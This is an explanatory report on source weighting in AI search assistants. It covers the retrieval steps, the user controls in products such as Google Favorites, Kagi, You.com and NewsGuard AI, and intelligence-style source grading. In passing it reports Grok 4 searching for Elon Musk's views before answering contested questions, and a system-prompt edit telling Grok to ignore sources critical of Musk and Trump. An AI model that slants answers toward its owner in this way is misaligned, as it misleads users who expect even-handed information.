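# Should AI assistants let users set their own source credibility weights?

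## What does it mean for an assistant to weight its sources?

An AI assistant, such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, is a program that answers questions in ordinary language using a large language model. The model is a system that learns from a very large body of text how to continue a piece of writing. Many assistants now search the web before they answer, so they must choose among the pages they find. Some pages never reach the model, others reach it but have little effect on the answer, and a few are linked beneath the answer. A *source weight* is any setting, numeric or not, that makes an assistant favour or discount a source at any of these stages.

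People disagree about whether users should be able to change these settings or the developer should set them for everyone. According to *AI's got news for you*, a report by the British think tank IPPR, 24% of people use AI to look for information every week, and AI companies make "invisible editorial choices" about what those people see.

### From a question to a cited answer

Iceland scheduled a referendum for 29 August 2026 on whether to resume talks about joining the European Union. Suppose a voter asked an assistant that summer whether membership would let foreign trawlers into Icelandic waters, and three pages addressed the question. A journalist at RÚV, the public broadcaster, writes that it depends on what the negotiators agree. An opinion writer on Vísir, a large news portal, answers no. A commentator on the website of Útvarp Saga, a radio station with a nationalist-leaning audience,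 answers yes, from the first day. These pages are invented examples from real outlets. *Curated retrieval versus open web search in public AI information services* (Einarsson, Einarsson and colleagues, 2026) examined how an assistant at the University of Iceland cited those outlets on similar questions.

Most assistants that search use *retrieval-augmented generation*, in which the language model answers from documents fetched for the question instead of relying only on its training. *Search Engines in the AI Era* (Venkit, Laban and colleagues, 2025) describes how a retriever finds documents, the system puts them into a prompt with the question, and the model writes an answer with links to the documents that support each statement. The full process has six steps (query, retrieval, reranking, reading, writing and citing), and a source weight can be applied at any of them.

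The assistant first turns the voter's question into search queries, often several narrower ones. The wording of these queries already favours some outlets. A query in English will turn up few Icelandic newspapers, and one that contains "loss of sovereignty" will mostly turn up people who fear it. Queries can also be biased much more directly. The technology news site The Decoder described logs in which Grok 4, an assistant from Elon Musk's company xAI, searched for Musk's own views before answering questions on abortion and immigration. Its written instructions did not include any such step. xAI later said that the searches had stopped.

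The next step is retrieval, in which a search engine returns candidate pages from those its crawlers, the programs that copy web pages, were able to collect. If RÚV blocked the crawlers, its weight would be zero regardless of its merits, and the voter would get an answer based on the other two outlets with no sign that anything was missing.

A search may return far more pages than the model needs, so many systems use *reranking*, which means reordering the pages and passing only the top few to the model. They usually rank pages by how closely they match the question, but the type of source can count as well. *Source-Aware Reranking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon, 2026) multiplies each document's match score by a weight for its type, ranging from 0.95 for peer-reviewed work to 0.30 for AI-generated text, with established news at 0.75 and blogs at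 0.50. Under a scheme like that, the Vísir opinion piece could drop out of the top few and an official page could take its place.

At the reading step, the model has the surviving pages in its prompt and has to work out what they jointly support. If all three Icelandic pages survive, it can side with one of them or conclude that the matter is open. A weight at this step affects how much each page counts, not which pages the model can read.

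When the model then writes its answer, it may put RÚV's "it depends" in the first sentence and Útvarp Saga's view in a subordinate clause, or leave the disagreement out. Venkit and colleagues watched 21 people, most of them researchers or industry experts, use three answer engines. Nineteen complained of one-sided answers. On debate questions, the systems tended to argue for whichever side the question implied, even when the retrieved sources covered both. The study is small and the products have changed since, but it suggests that users weight sources without knowing it by how they word their questions. For example, a voter who asks *why* membership would ruin the fisheries gives Útvarp Saga more weight.

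Citing is the last step, and it determines what the voter can check. Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Source Coverage and Citation Bias in LLM-based vs. Traditional Search Engines*, ran 55,936 queries on six AI search engines and on Google and Bing. The AI engines gave an average of 4.3 links per answer, compared with 10.3 on a conventional first page of results. Of all the domains in the study, 37% appeared only in the AI results.

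### Default weights

An assistant weights its sources even if it has no source settings. Its *default weights* are the ones it uses when nobody adjusts them, whether a person wrote them down or the model learned them in training.

An assistant that uses a conventional search engine inherits some of its source weights from the engine's ranking. These engines rank pages partly by the links that point to them (Google's PageRank is the best-known method) and partly by quality criteria such as E-E-A-T, Google's shorthand for experience, expertise, authoritativeness and trustworthiness.

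Others come from publishers' decisions about access. A website can post a file called robots.txt that asks crawlers to stay away. *Is Misinformation More Open?* (Steinacker-Olsztyn, Gosain and Dao, 2025) compared these files on 3,369 reputable news sites and 710 misinformation sites, classified using ratings from Media Bias/Fact Check, which scores outlets for accuracy and political bias. Among sites that had such a file, 60.0% of the reputable ones asked at least one AI crawler to stay away, compared with 9.1% of the misinformation sites. A system that obeys these files has fewer good pages to draw on, even though nobody intended it to favour bad sources.

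How much this changes answers varies by product. The think tank IPPR found in *Revealed* that Google's AI Overviews used the BBC in 52.5% of answers to news queries and Perplexity in 36%, while ChatGPT did not use it. In City AM's *BBC left out of ChatGPT AI news sources*, an OpenAI spokesperson explained that the company respects the choice of publishers that do not allow ChatGPT to use their content, so the BBC's accuracy played no part in its absence. Tobitt (2026), in *AI answers cite ‘narrow range’ of top newsbrands*, reported from the IPPR research that an average of 34% of each tool's journalistic citations went to a single brand. Across websites of every kind, however, Zhang and colleagues found that AI engines spread their citations slightly more evenly than Google or Bing.

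Training also leads models to weight some sources above others. *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (Khan, Amani and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which language models had to pick one of three articles on each of 3,855 news events, with one article each from a left-leaning, a centrist and a right-leaning outlet. When the researchers swapped the outlets' names but left the articles unchanged, the choices shifted with the names. Most of the larger models favoured left-leaning and centrist outlets, and an instruction not to favour any source did little to reduce the skew and sometimes made it worse. All twelve models in the wider study are well behind those of late 2026, but the larger ones had stronger preferences, so there is little reason to expect that scale alone will remove these preferences.

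In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) isolated the reading step by inventing the sources. They showed 13 models two conflicting tables about a fictional person, place or organisation, attributed each table to a source, and measured how far the attributions moved the probability of each answer. Overall, the models ranked government bodies first, newspapers second, and private individuals and social media accounts last. Opinions about particular outlets cannot explain this order, because the outlets were fictional. Repeating a claim from a lower-ranked source could reverse the order.

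Developers add further weights in writing, usually in the *system prompt*, the standing instructions that a model receives before the user's question. Fortune (2025) reported that in February 2025 an xAI employee added an instruction for Grok to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation", which the company withdrew once users noticed it. That July, *Users accuse Elon Musk’s Grok of a rightward tilt* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) reported a new instruction to assume that viewpoints from the media are biased. The software developer Simon Willison recorded another, that for questions about Grok itself, "third-party sources on the web and X cannot be trusted". Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution* (2026), which sets out how the company wants its model Claude to behave, contains a milder default, to use good judgment and show "appropriate skepticism toward content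 from low-quality or unreliable websites".

These layers interact, and the people who run a system may not foresee the result. The University of Iceland's assistant was instructed to prefer reputable sources and avoid opinion columns, yet across 287 answers from web search it never cited RÚV, the country's most widely used news source. Einarsson and colleagues then put the same questions to the same model, a few days apart, with a nearly identical prompt and the citations in a structured format. RÚV drew 50 citations in each of two runs. Readers would have had trouble spotting a problem in either case. Reviewers flagged at least one source as untrustworthy or irrelevant in 65 of the 187 web-search answers they read (35%), and those answers were about as fluent and to the point as the rest. Most flags were the judgment of a single reviewer, so the percentage is rough.

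### Reliability and credibility

A source weight usually applies to an outlet, but the voter wants to know whether one claim is true. *Source reliability* is how often a source's reports turn out to be true, judging by its record and competence. *Information credibility* is how likely one report is to be true, given everything else we know.

An assistant that judged a story's credibility only by its source's reliability would get both of the following cases wrong. Suppose RÚV reported that Brussels had offered Iceland control over the fishing quotas of every member state. RÚV's record would be unchanged, but the story would still be hard to believe, because a hoax or a misread document would be a more likely explanation than a real offer. Now suppose a commentator on Útvarp Saga's website gave the date of the referendum as 29 August, and parliament's records confirmed it. Einarsson and colleagues'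 reviewers flagged Útvarp Saga more often than any other outlet, but that would be no reason to doubt the date.

A single score for a whole domain can also hide differences in reliability within it. The reviewers flagged Vísir eight times, and every complaint about trustworthiness concerned an opinion piece by a member of the public, which Vísir publishes apart from its news. A low weight for the domain would count against its news reporting too. Reliability also depends on the subject. Khan and colleagues found that models chose papers attributed to the *New England Journal of Medicine* 96% of the time when the topic was health and 19% when it was computer vision, which is roughly how a sensible reader would treat a medical journal.

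### Display preferences and evidential weights

Source weights also differ in what they change. A *display preference* changes which sources the assistant shows or how it labels them, but not what it concludes. An *evidential weight* changes how much a source's report affects that conclusion.

Suppose the assistant would normally tell voters that access for foreign trawlers depends on the negotiations. One voter asks to see RÚV's report first, and another asks not to see links to Útvarp Saga. Both have set display preferences, and both still get the same answer. A third tells the assistant to believe Útvarp Saga over the other sources, and the assistant now says that the trawlers will come on the first day. That voter has set an evidential weight, which changes the assistant's account of the facts.

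A control's appearance doesn't show which kind it is, because the same control can act at different steps. A filter that removes Útvarp Saga's link after the model has written its answer is a display preference. If the filter acts at the retrieval step, the model never reads the page, so any evidence on it gets no weight and the conclusion may change. The voter would see a missing link in both cases, so counting citations is not enough to tell them apart. The test is to run the question with the setting on and off and compare the conclusions.

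A display preference that doesn't change the assistant's conclusion may still influence the reader's. Zhang and colleagues point to earlier research on AI search in which the number and type of citations strongly affected users' judgments, even when the citations were wrong.

### The forms of control, and who could hold them

| Form | What it does | Display preference or evidential weight |
|---|---|---|
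| Label | Attaches a note or score to a source | Display, unless the model takes the label into account |
| Ranking boost | Moves a source up the results | Display if it only reorders links; evidential if it affects which pages the model reads |
| Block list | Removes the sources on the list | Display after the answer; evidential before it |
| Allow list | Removes every source not on the list | As for a block list, but with a much larger effect |
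| Numeric weight | Gives a source or a type of source a number | Depends on whether the number affects only the links or also the conclusion |
| Plain-language instruction | Tells the model in words which sources to favour | Either, and only as far as the model complies |

Software can enforce a block list, but an instruction is weaker. When Einarsson and colleagues listed trusted domains in the prompt, the share of citations to those domains rose only from 12% to 21%.

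Four parties could set such controls. The developer trains the model and writes its general rules. A business or public body that deploys the assistant, as the University of Iceland did, can add its own rules. A *rating body*, such as Media Bias/Fact Check, publishes reliability scores for outlets or websites, but has influence only if one of the other parties adopts its scores. The user comes last in most current arrangements. Under Anthropic's published rules, businesses may adjust Claude's behaviour within limits set by Anthropic, and users may adjust it further within limits set by the business. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes a comparable framework, which ranks OpenAI's instructions above those of developers who use its models, and those developers' instructions above those of users.

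Researchers who have measured default weights tend to want users to have more say. Khan and colleagues write that tools to calibrate or override source preferences could become essential. Einarsson and colleagues worry that an approved list concentrates editorial power in whoever maintains it, and they suggest letting users limit which domains a query can draw on. Neither team tested what users would do with such controls.

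Every assistant has default weights, so the question is who sets each weight and within what limits. A developer might let the voter hide every link to Útvarp Saga, but not let the assistant treat the station's claims as stronger evidence than the text of an EU treaty. A university might fix the evidential weights for questions of law and let its readers choose the order of the links.

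## What control over sources do assistants give users today?

Google's source control probably has the widest reach, and it lets people favour a website but not discount one. A few smaller companies go further and let users change which sources the model answers from. The best-known chatbots mostly leave users to explain their preferences in words, within rules the developers publish.

### Google's Preferred Sources and Favorites

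Google's Preferred Sources feature initially applied only to Top Stories, the block of news links that Google shows for topical searches. *How to select your preferred sources in Top Stories in Search* (Osborn, 2025) announced its launch in the United States and India on 12 August 2025. Users picked sites they liked, and Google showed those sites' articles more often when they had something fresh and relevant, though other sites still appeared. Top Stories contains links and no written answer, so the feature affected only which links users saw. Google released it worldwide in December 2025, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Search Adds Preferred Sources Help Docs* (2026).

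On 27 May 2026 Google extended Preferred Sources to AI Overviews, the summaries that a language model writes above search results, and to AI Mode, a version of Search that works like a chatbot. Google promised in *New ways to find your favorite sources and original content* to clearly label links from the sites a user had chosen. At first, according to Li's *Google AI Mode and AI Overviews will highlight your Preferred Sources*, a label appeared only when the response already included a chosen site, and Google was still working on using the choices as a ranking signal. An Icelandic voter who had chosen RÚV would have seen a label if Google's systems had picked RÚV anyway, but the choice would not have made RÚV more likely to appear.

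Google made the feature more prominent that autumn. *Google Puts Inline Links Higher In More AI Search Responses* (Southern, 2026) reported that Google had expanded the carousels, or scrolling rows of links, that highlight Preferred Sources. A few days later, *Google AI Mode Citations With Source Preferences For Preferred Sources* (Schwartz, 2026) reported that Google was testing a button beside AI Mode's citations that opened the user's list for editing. Schwartz could not see the button and relied on another user's video.

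On 1 December 2026 Google merged Preferred Sources with the follow button in Discover, its feed of recommended articles, and called the result Favorites. Existing choices carried over automatically, according to Keverenge (2026), in *Google's new Favorites feature unifies your preferred sources across Search and Discover*. This is convenient, but someone who followed a site in Discover for its football coverage may now find it favoured in AI answers about the economy.

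Choosing a favourite source now affects which links appear in AI answers, as well as how they look. In its documentation, Google tells site owners that a favourite's content is "more likely to appear as a supporting link" in AI Mode and AI Overviews, with a badge. The ranking change that Li described as a plan in May is therefore now in effect, at least for links.

Whether a favourite source can also change an answer's conclusion depends on which step it affects. Schwartz (2026), in *Google Explains How Links Are Selected & Shown In AI Overviews & AI Mode*, quotes Google's account that the model works from snippets of ranked search results to produce an AI Overview. Google's systems later choose which supporting links to show, balancing relevance and quality against layout and diversity.

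A favourite is a display preference if it affects only that final choice of links, but it is also an evidential weight if it moves a site up the results that supply the snippets. Google's phrase "supporting link" fits the first reading better, and the documentation describes no effect on the wording of answers.

Users can favour a domain or subdomain but not a section within one, so a voter who trusts a newspaper's reporters but not its columnists must usually favour both. A site can appear as a favourite in AI answers only if its owner has included it in Google's AI search features. Google said in its May announcement that any website that publishes fresh content was eligible, so a site does not need a good record.

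Google's usage figures show interest in the feature but not how many people use it. By May 2026, users had chosen more than 345,000 different websites. Keverenge reported in December that use had grown more than sevenfold during 2026, but gave no starting figure. In the same year, Google added more languages and the AI features, and many publishers asked readers to select them. Google says that people are twice as likely to click through to a source they have chosen, but people choose sites they already like and would probably click on them more often even without the badge. To measure the badge's effect, Google would have to hide it from some of the users who had chosen the same sites.

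### Controls that change what the model reads

Kagi, an ad-free subscription search engine, lets users raise, lower or block individual sites in their results. It also has "lenses", which limit a search to a short list of sites. A lens can restrict the web searches that Kagi's AI assistant runs, so it can change which sources the model can use.

It is less clear how much the site rankings affect the assistant. On Kagi's feedback forum, the user Thibaultmol complained that when the assistant cites a bad source, users can't change the site's ranking from the citation and have to find the site in ordinary search first. Another user replied that rankings can also be changed on the settings page, but agreed that this was awkward. The complaint makes most sense if the rankings do affect the assistant, though it doesn't prove that they do. If they do, blocking a site would keep its pages from the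 model, while lowering its ranking would matter only when there were enough better-ranked pages to replace it.

You.com, another search company, has described a control that clearly changes the answer. Its undated help page, *Trusted Source Management*, explains how users can open a list of the sources behind a response, give a thumbs-up to pages or domains they trust, and click an X to remove others. When they press "Save & Regenerate", the assistant writes a new response. If the Icelandic voter removed Útvarp Saga's page and regenerated the answer, the model would have to answer without the claim that foreign trawlers will come on the first day.

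This design lets users see the effect of their choice, because they first get an answer under the default weights and can compare it with the new one. Users who set up a block list months ago can't make that comparison. But assistants can word their answer to the same question differently each time, so a small change after regenerating may be chance. You.com's page doesn't explain how much a thumbs-up counts or whether it affects the search, the reranking or the model's instructions.

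Gloo, a technology company that serves churches and other Christian organisations, offers an allow list. Jantzi explains in *Using Source Filtering to Customize Your AI Experience* that users tick the authors and content creators whose work should influence the assistant's responses. Gloo still decides which sources they can choose from. Letting users choose seems sensible for questions of doctrine, because a Catholic and a Baptist may want answers from different authorities without either being mistaken about how often a source is right.

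The same setting is harder to defend for questions of fact, and it applies to every conversation, so a list someone built for help with a sermon would still apply when they asked about a medicine. You.com's thumbs-up affects only later responses in the same chat thread.

The two companies also give users opposite advice. Gloo recommends selecting fewer, more trusted sources to get "highly focused" responses. You.com warns that removing too many sources may leave the model unable to give a comprehensive answer. Both can be right, because a short list of good sources will produce a consistent answer but may leave out a document that contradicts it.

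### ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Perplexity

The large general-purpose assistants rely more on written instructions. ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Perplexity all let users write standing instructions for later conversations, which can include source preferences such as "use official statistics where they exist" or "do not rely on Útvarp Saga". Unlike a list of domains, these instructions can distinguish a newspaper's reporting from its opinion pages, or tell the model to trust a medical journal only on medicine. But the model may not follow them, and the user has no easy way to check whether it did.

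Perplexity has also let users limit a search to broad types of sources, such as academic papers or social media. Google announced Favorites for Search and Discover, but not for the separate Gemini app.

Companies that build products on these models have had firmer controls. In 2025 Anthropic and Perplexity let them list either the domains a web search could use or the domains it had to avoid. OpenAI's search tool accepted a list of permitted domains, and Google let customers of its cloud service exclude domains from Gemini's searches. These filters act before the model reads anything, so they are evidential weights. A newspaper could use one to build an assistant that searches only its own archive, and its readers would get that limit whether they wanted it or not. A business could also offer the filter to its users as a setting, so the technical means for user control already exist, and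 whether ordinary users get a block list is mostly a product decision.

### A list that the provider fixes

NewsGuard AI, a chatbot launched in June 2026, takes the opposite approach to You.com and Gloo. Its maker, NewsGuard, has had journalists score news websites on nine criteria of credibility and transparency since 2018. The chatbot lets NewsGuard apply these scores without waiting for another company to adopt them.

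NewsGuard draws on an inventory of more than 12,000 news and information sites, including small newsletters, think tanks, hospitals and universities. It excludes sites that promote provably false claims, are operated by a hostile foreign power, or score below 60 out of 100. NewsGuard sets the criteria, the scores and the cut-off. A user who disagrees with an exclusion can read the published explanation of the rating, but can only avoid the exclusion by using a different chatbot.

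The cut-off turns a graded score into a yes-or-no decision, so a chatbot can use a site with 60 points but not one with 59. NewsGuard doesn't say whether a site with 95 points counts for more than one with 60. If the only detailed report on a question came from an excluded local site, the chatbot couldn't use it, even if the report were accurate.

NewsGuard also checks individual claims. It keeps a catalogue of 64,000 false claims that have spread online, and the chatbot is meant to cite the company's debunking instead of repeating them. This can catch a false claim in a generally reliable newspaper, but only if NewsGuard's staff have already examined the claim, which they often won't have done for a breaking story.

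NewsGuard presents its chatbot as a response to its own audits of rival chatbots. It says those rivals repeat false claims about a third of the time on controversial news topics. NewsGuard also plans to share revenue with the publishers its chatbot cites. This gives publishers a reason to make their work available, but it also means NewsGuard's ratings help determine which publishers can be paid.

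### What the developers' rules allow

OpenAI and Anthropic publish behaviour rules that limit what a user's instructions about sources can achieve. On 29 October 2026, OpenAI released a new edition of its Model Spec. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* describes the new edition as organised around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care.

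Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes supporting human agency as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves, and honesty as being truthful about what the model knows and is uncertain about. These two values can conflict when a user wants to set how much weight a source's evidence gets. For example, a voter might tell ChatGPT to believe the radio station Útvarp Saga over an EU treaty. If the model then reports the station's claim as established, it follows the voter's choice but misstates what the evidence supports.

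The Model Spec deals with many conflicts by giving each principle a level. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) compares the new edition with an earlier one and finds the hierarchy fundamentally unchanged. Users can explicitly override principles at the "user level". Guidelines are weaker defaults that can give way to context without an explicit request. Only OpenAI can change principles at the "root level".

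Mowshowitz's *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* lists "Assume an objective point of view" among the user-level rules of the February 2025 edition, meaning the defaults that users can change. Under that rule, the model was supposed to describe significant views fairly, particularly those with support from reliable sources, and to give each view attention in proportion to its support. The rule in effect set a default weighting of evidence, in words. Users could change this default, so a voter could ask for the strongest one-sided case against EU membership, knowing that the result would be one-sided. It is less clear that the same permission covers an instruction to treat one side's sources as correct in every later answer, because the voter may forget the instruction and read those answers as neutral.

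OpenAI wants its model to speak up about choices that a user might regret, but to leave the decision to the user. In a passage that Mowshowitz quotes, the company allows the model to raise relevant information and overlooked consequences, but warns against a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants". For sources, this would mean telling the voter that the treaty text contradicts Útvarp Saga and then letting the voter decide. OpenAI's approach therefore seems to favour following a source preference openly over ignoring it or silently obeying it.

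The new edition also includes guidance on how memories and earlier conversations should inform the model's view of a user's preferences. The model could therefore infer source weights that the user never set. If the voter often asks for summaries of Útvarp Saga's articles, the model might infer that the voter trusts the station, when the voter is actually a journalist who monitors it. Mowshowitz reads the guidance as meaning that the model should adjust to a user's history but not overgeneralise from it. All of this describes intended behaviour, and Cornelißen (2026), in *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern*, quotes OpenAI's caution that its production models "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec".

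Anthropic uses its constitution in training and calls it the final authority on how it wants Claude to behave, but also warns that Claude might not always follow it. Claude is told to be sceptical of unreliable websites but has to judge which ones are unreliable. Under the text published in January 2026, Claude should give balanced information on contested questions by default, though businesses that deploy it can adjust this. Where the evidence is clear, Claude should generally say so plainly, even if some people will not welcome it. A user could therefore ask Claude to look at certain sources first, but saying that they distrust official statistics should not be enough to make it deny a well-supported figure.

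The table shows who sets the weights in each product. In the last column, "evidential" means that the control can change the assistant's conclusions, though it may not do so on every question.

| Product or control | Who sets the weight | Form | Display preference or evidential weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google Favorites | User | Ranking boost and label | Apparently display |
| Kagi site rankings | User | Boost, demotion or block | Evidential if they reach the assistant's searches |
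| Kagi lenses | User | Allow list | Evidential when the assistant searches with one |
| You.com Trusted Source Management | User | Boost and block list | Evidential |
| Gloo source filter | User, from sources Gloo offers | Allow list | Evidential |
| Standing instructions in ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Perplexity | User, within the developer's rules | Plain-language instruction | Either, as far as the model complies |
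| Domain filters for companies that build on these models | The company building the product | Allow list or block list, depending on the provider | Evidential |
| NewsGuard AI | NewsGuard | Allow list and catalogue of false claims | Evidential |

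## How do intelligence services grade sources, and how well does it work?

Most current source controls give each outlet a single setting, such as a tick, a thumbs-up or a score out of 100. Many intelligence services instead give each report two grades, one for its source and one for its content. Researchers have tested how officers and analysts use these grades, and their studies provide some evidence on what happens when people weight sources by hand.

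### The Admiralty Code

The two grades, a letter for source reliability and a number for information credibility, are usually called the Admiralty Code or the NATO System. *The effect of source reliability and information credibility on judgments* (Kelly, Budescu and colleagues, 2025) traces the system to the British Admiralty's Naval Intelligence Division during the Second World War. NATO still uses it. The table condenses the US Army's definitions.

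| Letter | Source reliability | Number | Information credibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Completely reliable: no doubts, and a perfect record | 1 | Confirmed: independent sources agree, and the report is logical and fits what else is known |
| B | Usually reliable: minor doubts, and right most of the time | 2 | Probably true: no confirmation, but logical and consistent with other information |
| C | Fairly reliable: some doubts, but has been right before | 3 | Possibly true: no confirmation, fairly logical, and agrees with some other information |
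| D | Not usually reliable: serious doubts, but has been right before | 4 | Doubtful: possible but not logical, and there is no other information on the subject |
| E | Unreliable: a history of invalid information | 5 | Improbable: not logical, and other information contradicts it |
| F | Cannot be judged: no basis for an opinion of the source | 6 | Cannot be judged: no basis for an opinion of the report |

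Graders must judge the letter and the number independently. This is meant to stop them from believing a weak story because its source has a good reputation, or dismissing a true one because its source has a bad reputation. Any letter can go with any number, so the imaginary RÚV story about fishing quotas might get an A5, meaning an improbable report from an excellent source.

F and 6 mean that the grader has no basis for a judgment. F suits a source that nobody has used before, and 6 suits information so new that there is nothing to compare it with. Both come last in the table, but an F does not mean that a source is less reliable than one graded E.

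Suppose a clerk at a foreign port reports that a naval supply ship will sail on Thursday. The officer who receives the report first looks up the clerk's record. The service was able to check ten earlier reports, and eight were right, so the officer grades the clerk B. The Code sets no percentage for B, and a stricter colleague might choose C.

The officer then tries to judge the claim without considering who sent it. The ship took on fuel yesterday, which fits a departure, but no other source has given a date, so the officer rates the claim 2. The report goes to the analysts as B2.

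The next morning, a satellite photograph shows the ship in dry dock without its propeller. The officer changes the number to 5 but leaves the letter at B for now, because one doubtful report does not outweigh the clerk's record. If a second informant had also said Thursday, the officer could have changed the number to 1, but only after making sure that this informant had not heard it from the clerk.

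The definitions themselves have weak points. Grade 1 is about confirmation, while grades 2 to 5 are mostly about plausibility, and a few sources could confirm the same very unlikely story. Grade 4, for when there is no other information on the subject, is hard to distinguish from grade 6, for when there is no basis for a judgment.

### How officers assign the grades

During a US Army field exercise, Baker, McKendry and Mace (1968) looked at the grades on spot reports, short messages about what a unit has just seen or heard. *Subjective Interpretation of Reliability and Accuracy Scales for Evaluating Military Intelligence* (Samet, 1975) summarises their findings. Fewer than half of the reports had any grades. In 87% of the grades, the letter and the number had the same rank (A1, B2, C3 and so on). B2 alone made up 74%.

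Reliable sources send more true reports than unreliable ones, so the letter and the number should often match even when graders judge them separately. The diagonal pattern therefore doesn't prove that graders broke the independence rule. The share of reports graded B2 is a bigger problem, because a grade given to three reports in four does little to help an analyst decide which ones to believe. Irwin and Mandel (2019), in *Improving information evaluation for intelligence production*, call B2 the "accountability sweet spot" and suggest that officers like it because it presents the information as valuable without making the grader look overconfident or uncritical.

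Samet also describes a follow-up in which Baker and Mace compared the grades that officers on an intelligence course gave to reports with the school's answers. The officers differed from the school on reliability about one time in seven and on credibility 49% of the time. A flow diagram that led them through the decision with simple questions did not help. Judging a claim seems to be harder than judging a source, at least for people who can look up the source's record.

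Samet's own experiment tested how 37 army captains near the end of an intelligence course understood the grades. They did the same tasks twice, two weeks apart. In one task they saw only one of a report's two grades and estimated how likely each value of the other was. Ten captains answered as if the letter gave no clue to the number, and the other 27 expected the two to match. Asked directly, 24 of the 37 said they could not truly make the two judgments independently.

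Samet thought they had a point. If an officer knows nothing about a report except who sent it, the best estimate of its truth is how often that source has been right. There is still a good reason for the rule, because the analyst who receives a B2 report will take the B into account. If the officer had already let the clerk's reputation improve the number, that reputation would count twice.

### What the grades mean to their readers

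In another task, Samet asked the captains to imagine a report that the enemy would attack their camp the next day. The report had only a letter grade or only a number grade, and the captains had to give the probability of an attack. The table shows their average answers.

| Letter alone | Average probability | Number alone | Average probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.86 | 1 | 0.93 |
| B | 0.73 | 2 | 0.79 |
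| C | 0.57 | 3 | 0.61 |
| D | 0.36 | 4 | 0.38 |
| E | 0.18 | 5 | 0.21 |

The averages fall steadily from grade to grade, but individual captains disagreed widely. Their answers ranged from 0.40 to 0.80 for both "fairly reliable" and "possibly true", and from 0.03 to 0.53 for "improbable". An officer could grade a source C ("fairly reliable") to mean that 40% of its reports are true, and a colleague could take the same grade to mean 80%.

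The captains agreed much better on the order of the grades. Samet had them give a probability for each of the 25 combinations of a letter from A to E and a number from 1 to 5. Across all pairs of captains, the average correlation between rankings was 0.89, where 1 is perfect agreement. Each captain's numbers also stayed fairly steady from one session to the next.

Samet also showed the captains pairs of reports, such as one graded A3 and one graded C1, and asked which was more likely to be true. Kelly and colleagues note that in about a third of cases, these choices did not clearly match the probabilities the same captain had given. Most captains contradicted themselves at least once.

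Even so, 21 of the 37 wanted to replace the two scales with one, such as the likelihood that a report is correct, and Samet recommended the same. Each report would get a single probability that took everything into account, including the source's record. The service would still keep a running score for each source, perhaps with separate scores for different kinds of information.

### When the two grades conflict

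An analyst who receives an A5 or an E1 report has to decide whether the letter or the number matters more. The captains in Samet's study relied mostly on the number. On average, they gave an A5 report a probability of 0.38 and an E1 report about 0.75. One step down in the number lowered the probability by about 15 percentage points, compared with 7 for one step down in the letter. This is sensible for E1, because independent sources have confirmed the report and the original source's unreliability hardly matters.

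Mandel, Irwin, Dhami and Budescu (2023) asked whether conflicting grades also make people's judgments less consistent. In two small experiments with 57 participants in total, intelligence analysts used only a report's grades to judge how likely it was to be accurate, and they judged some pairs of grades twice. Their two judgments were closer together when the grades matched, as in A1 and E5, than when they conflicted, as in A5 and E1.

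Kelly and colleagues, including three of the four researchers from the 2023 study, suspected that its scoring method had produced this result. People give A1 reports probabilities near 100% and E5 reports probabilities near zero, and the 2023 measure of error tends to be lower at those extremes. They repeated the test with 74 Canadian and British analysts and 175 members of the public, using a measure that penalizes extreme answers slightly more. In both groups, error was lowest for partial mismatches such as A3 and C1. The advantage of matching grades also disappeared when they rescored the 2023 data with the new measure.

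Neither measure is neutral, so the fairest comparison is between grades that people place near the middle of the scale. In the 2023 data, judgments of C3 varied less than those of E1, but the difference between C3 and A5 could have been due to chance. Kelly and colleagues call the evidence inconclusive, and it would be rash to design a product assuming that conflicting grades confuse people.

Participants rated each combination of grades for accuracy, informativeness, trustworthiness and how likely they would be to use the information. Both grades affected all four ratings. When the grades conflicted, the analysts rated E1 as more accurate than A5 but showed no clear preference in the two milder conflicts. The public showed no clear preference in any of the three.

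By contrast, analysts rated the report with the better source as more trustworthy in all three conflicts, and the public did so in two, even though the question was about the information and not the source. The word "trust" apparently makes people think about who is speaking. Among the analysts, though, only the accuracy rating consistently predicted whether they would use a report.

Samet found a much stronger preference for the number than Kelly and colleagues did. Kelly and colleagues suggest this may be because Samet attached the grades to a concrete report about an attack, while their own participants saw the grades alone. A report of a specific event may lead people to think harder about whether it happened.

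These experiments measure how people read grades. They don't show whether B2 reports turn out to be true more often than C3 reports, which is what an analyst most needs to know. Intelligence services also have trouble judging their finished work. *How do we know if an intelligence analytic product is good?* (Riehle, 2025) describes three tests they have used: whether an analysis met professional standards, whether it was accurate, and whether it made a difference to a decision-maker. Riehle finds none of them perfect.

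### Is a common code worth keeping?

Irwin and Mandel argue that methods such as the Admiralty Code "mask rather than effectively guide subjectivity". A B2 rating rests on one officer's private idea of what "usually reliable" means, which the analyst cannot see, even though the rating looks like a measurement. Irwin and Mandel would replace rigid, all-purpose methods with flexible guidelines suited to the context, and they list questions analysts could routinely ask about a piece of information.

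Their criticism fits Samet's findings well, but that doesn't show that flexible guidelines would work better than a code. Guidelines would let an officer explain that the clerk is good on sailing dates and poor on cargo, but they would also make reports harder to compare, and two officers could work through the same questions and still disagree. A code at least produces grades that a supervisor can count, and Baker, McKendry and Mace needed such grades to discover how often people wrote B2.

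The strong agreement on rank order also counts in the Code's favour, because an analyst with 40 reports and an hour to read them can start with the best grades, even if nobody agrees on what probability B2 stands for. The Code is less suited to telling a commander how likely an attack is. More than 80% of Samet's captains blamed the Code's problems on officers who misused the scales, but Samet mostly blamed the scales themselves.

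A code could also have better categories. Kelly and colleagues mention a proposal by Icard to rate the source as honest, imprecise or dishonest and the content as true, indeterminate or false. Unlike the letters A to F, this would distinguish a careless source from a lying one. That distinction matters because a liar may be accurate about everything except the most important subject. Kelly and colleagues recommend testing such alternatives against the Admiralty Code.

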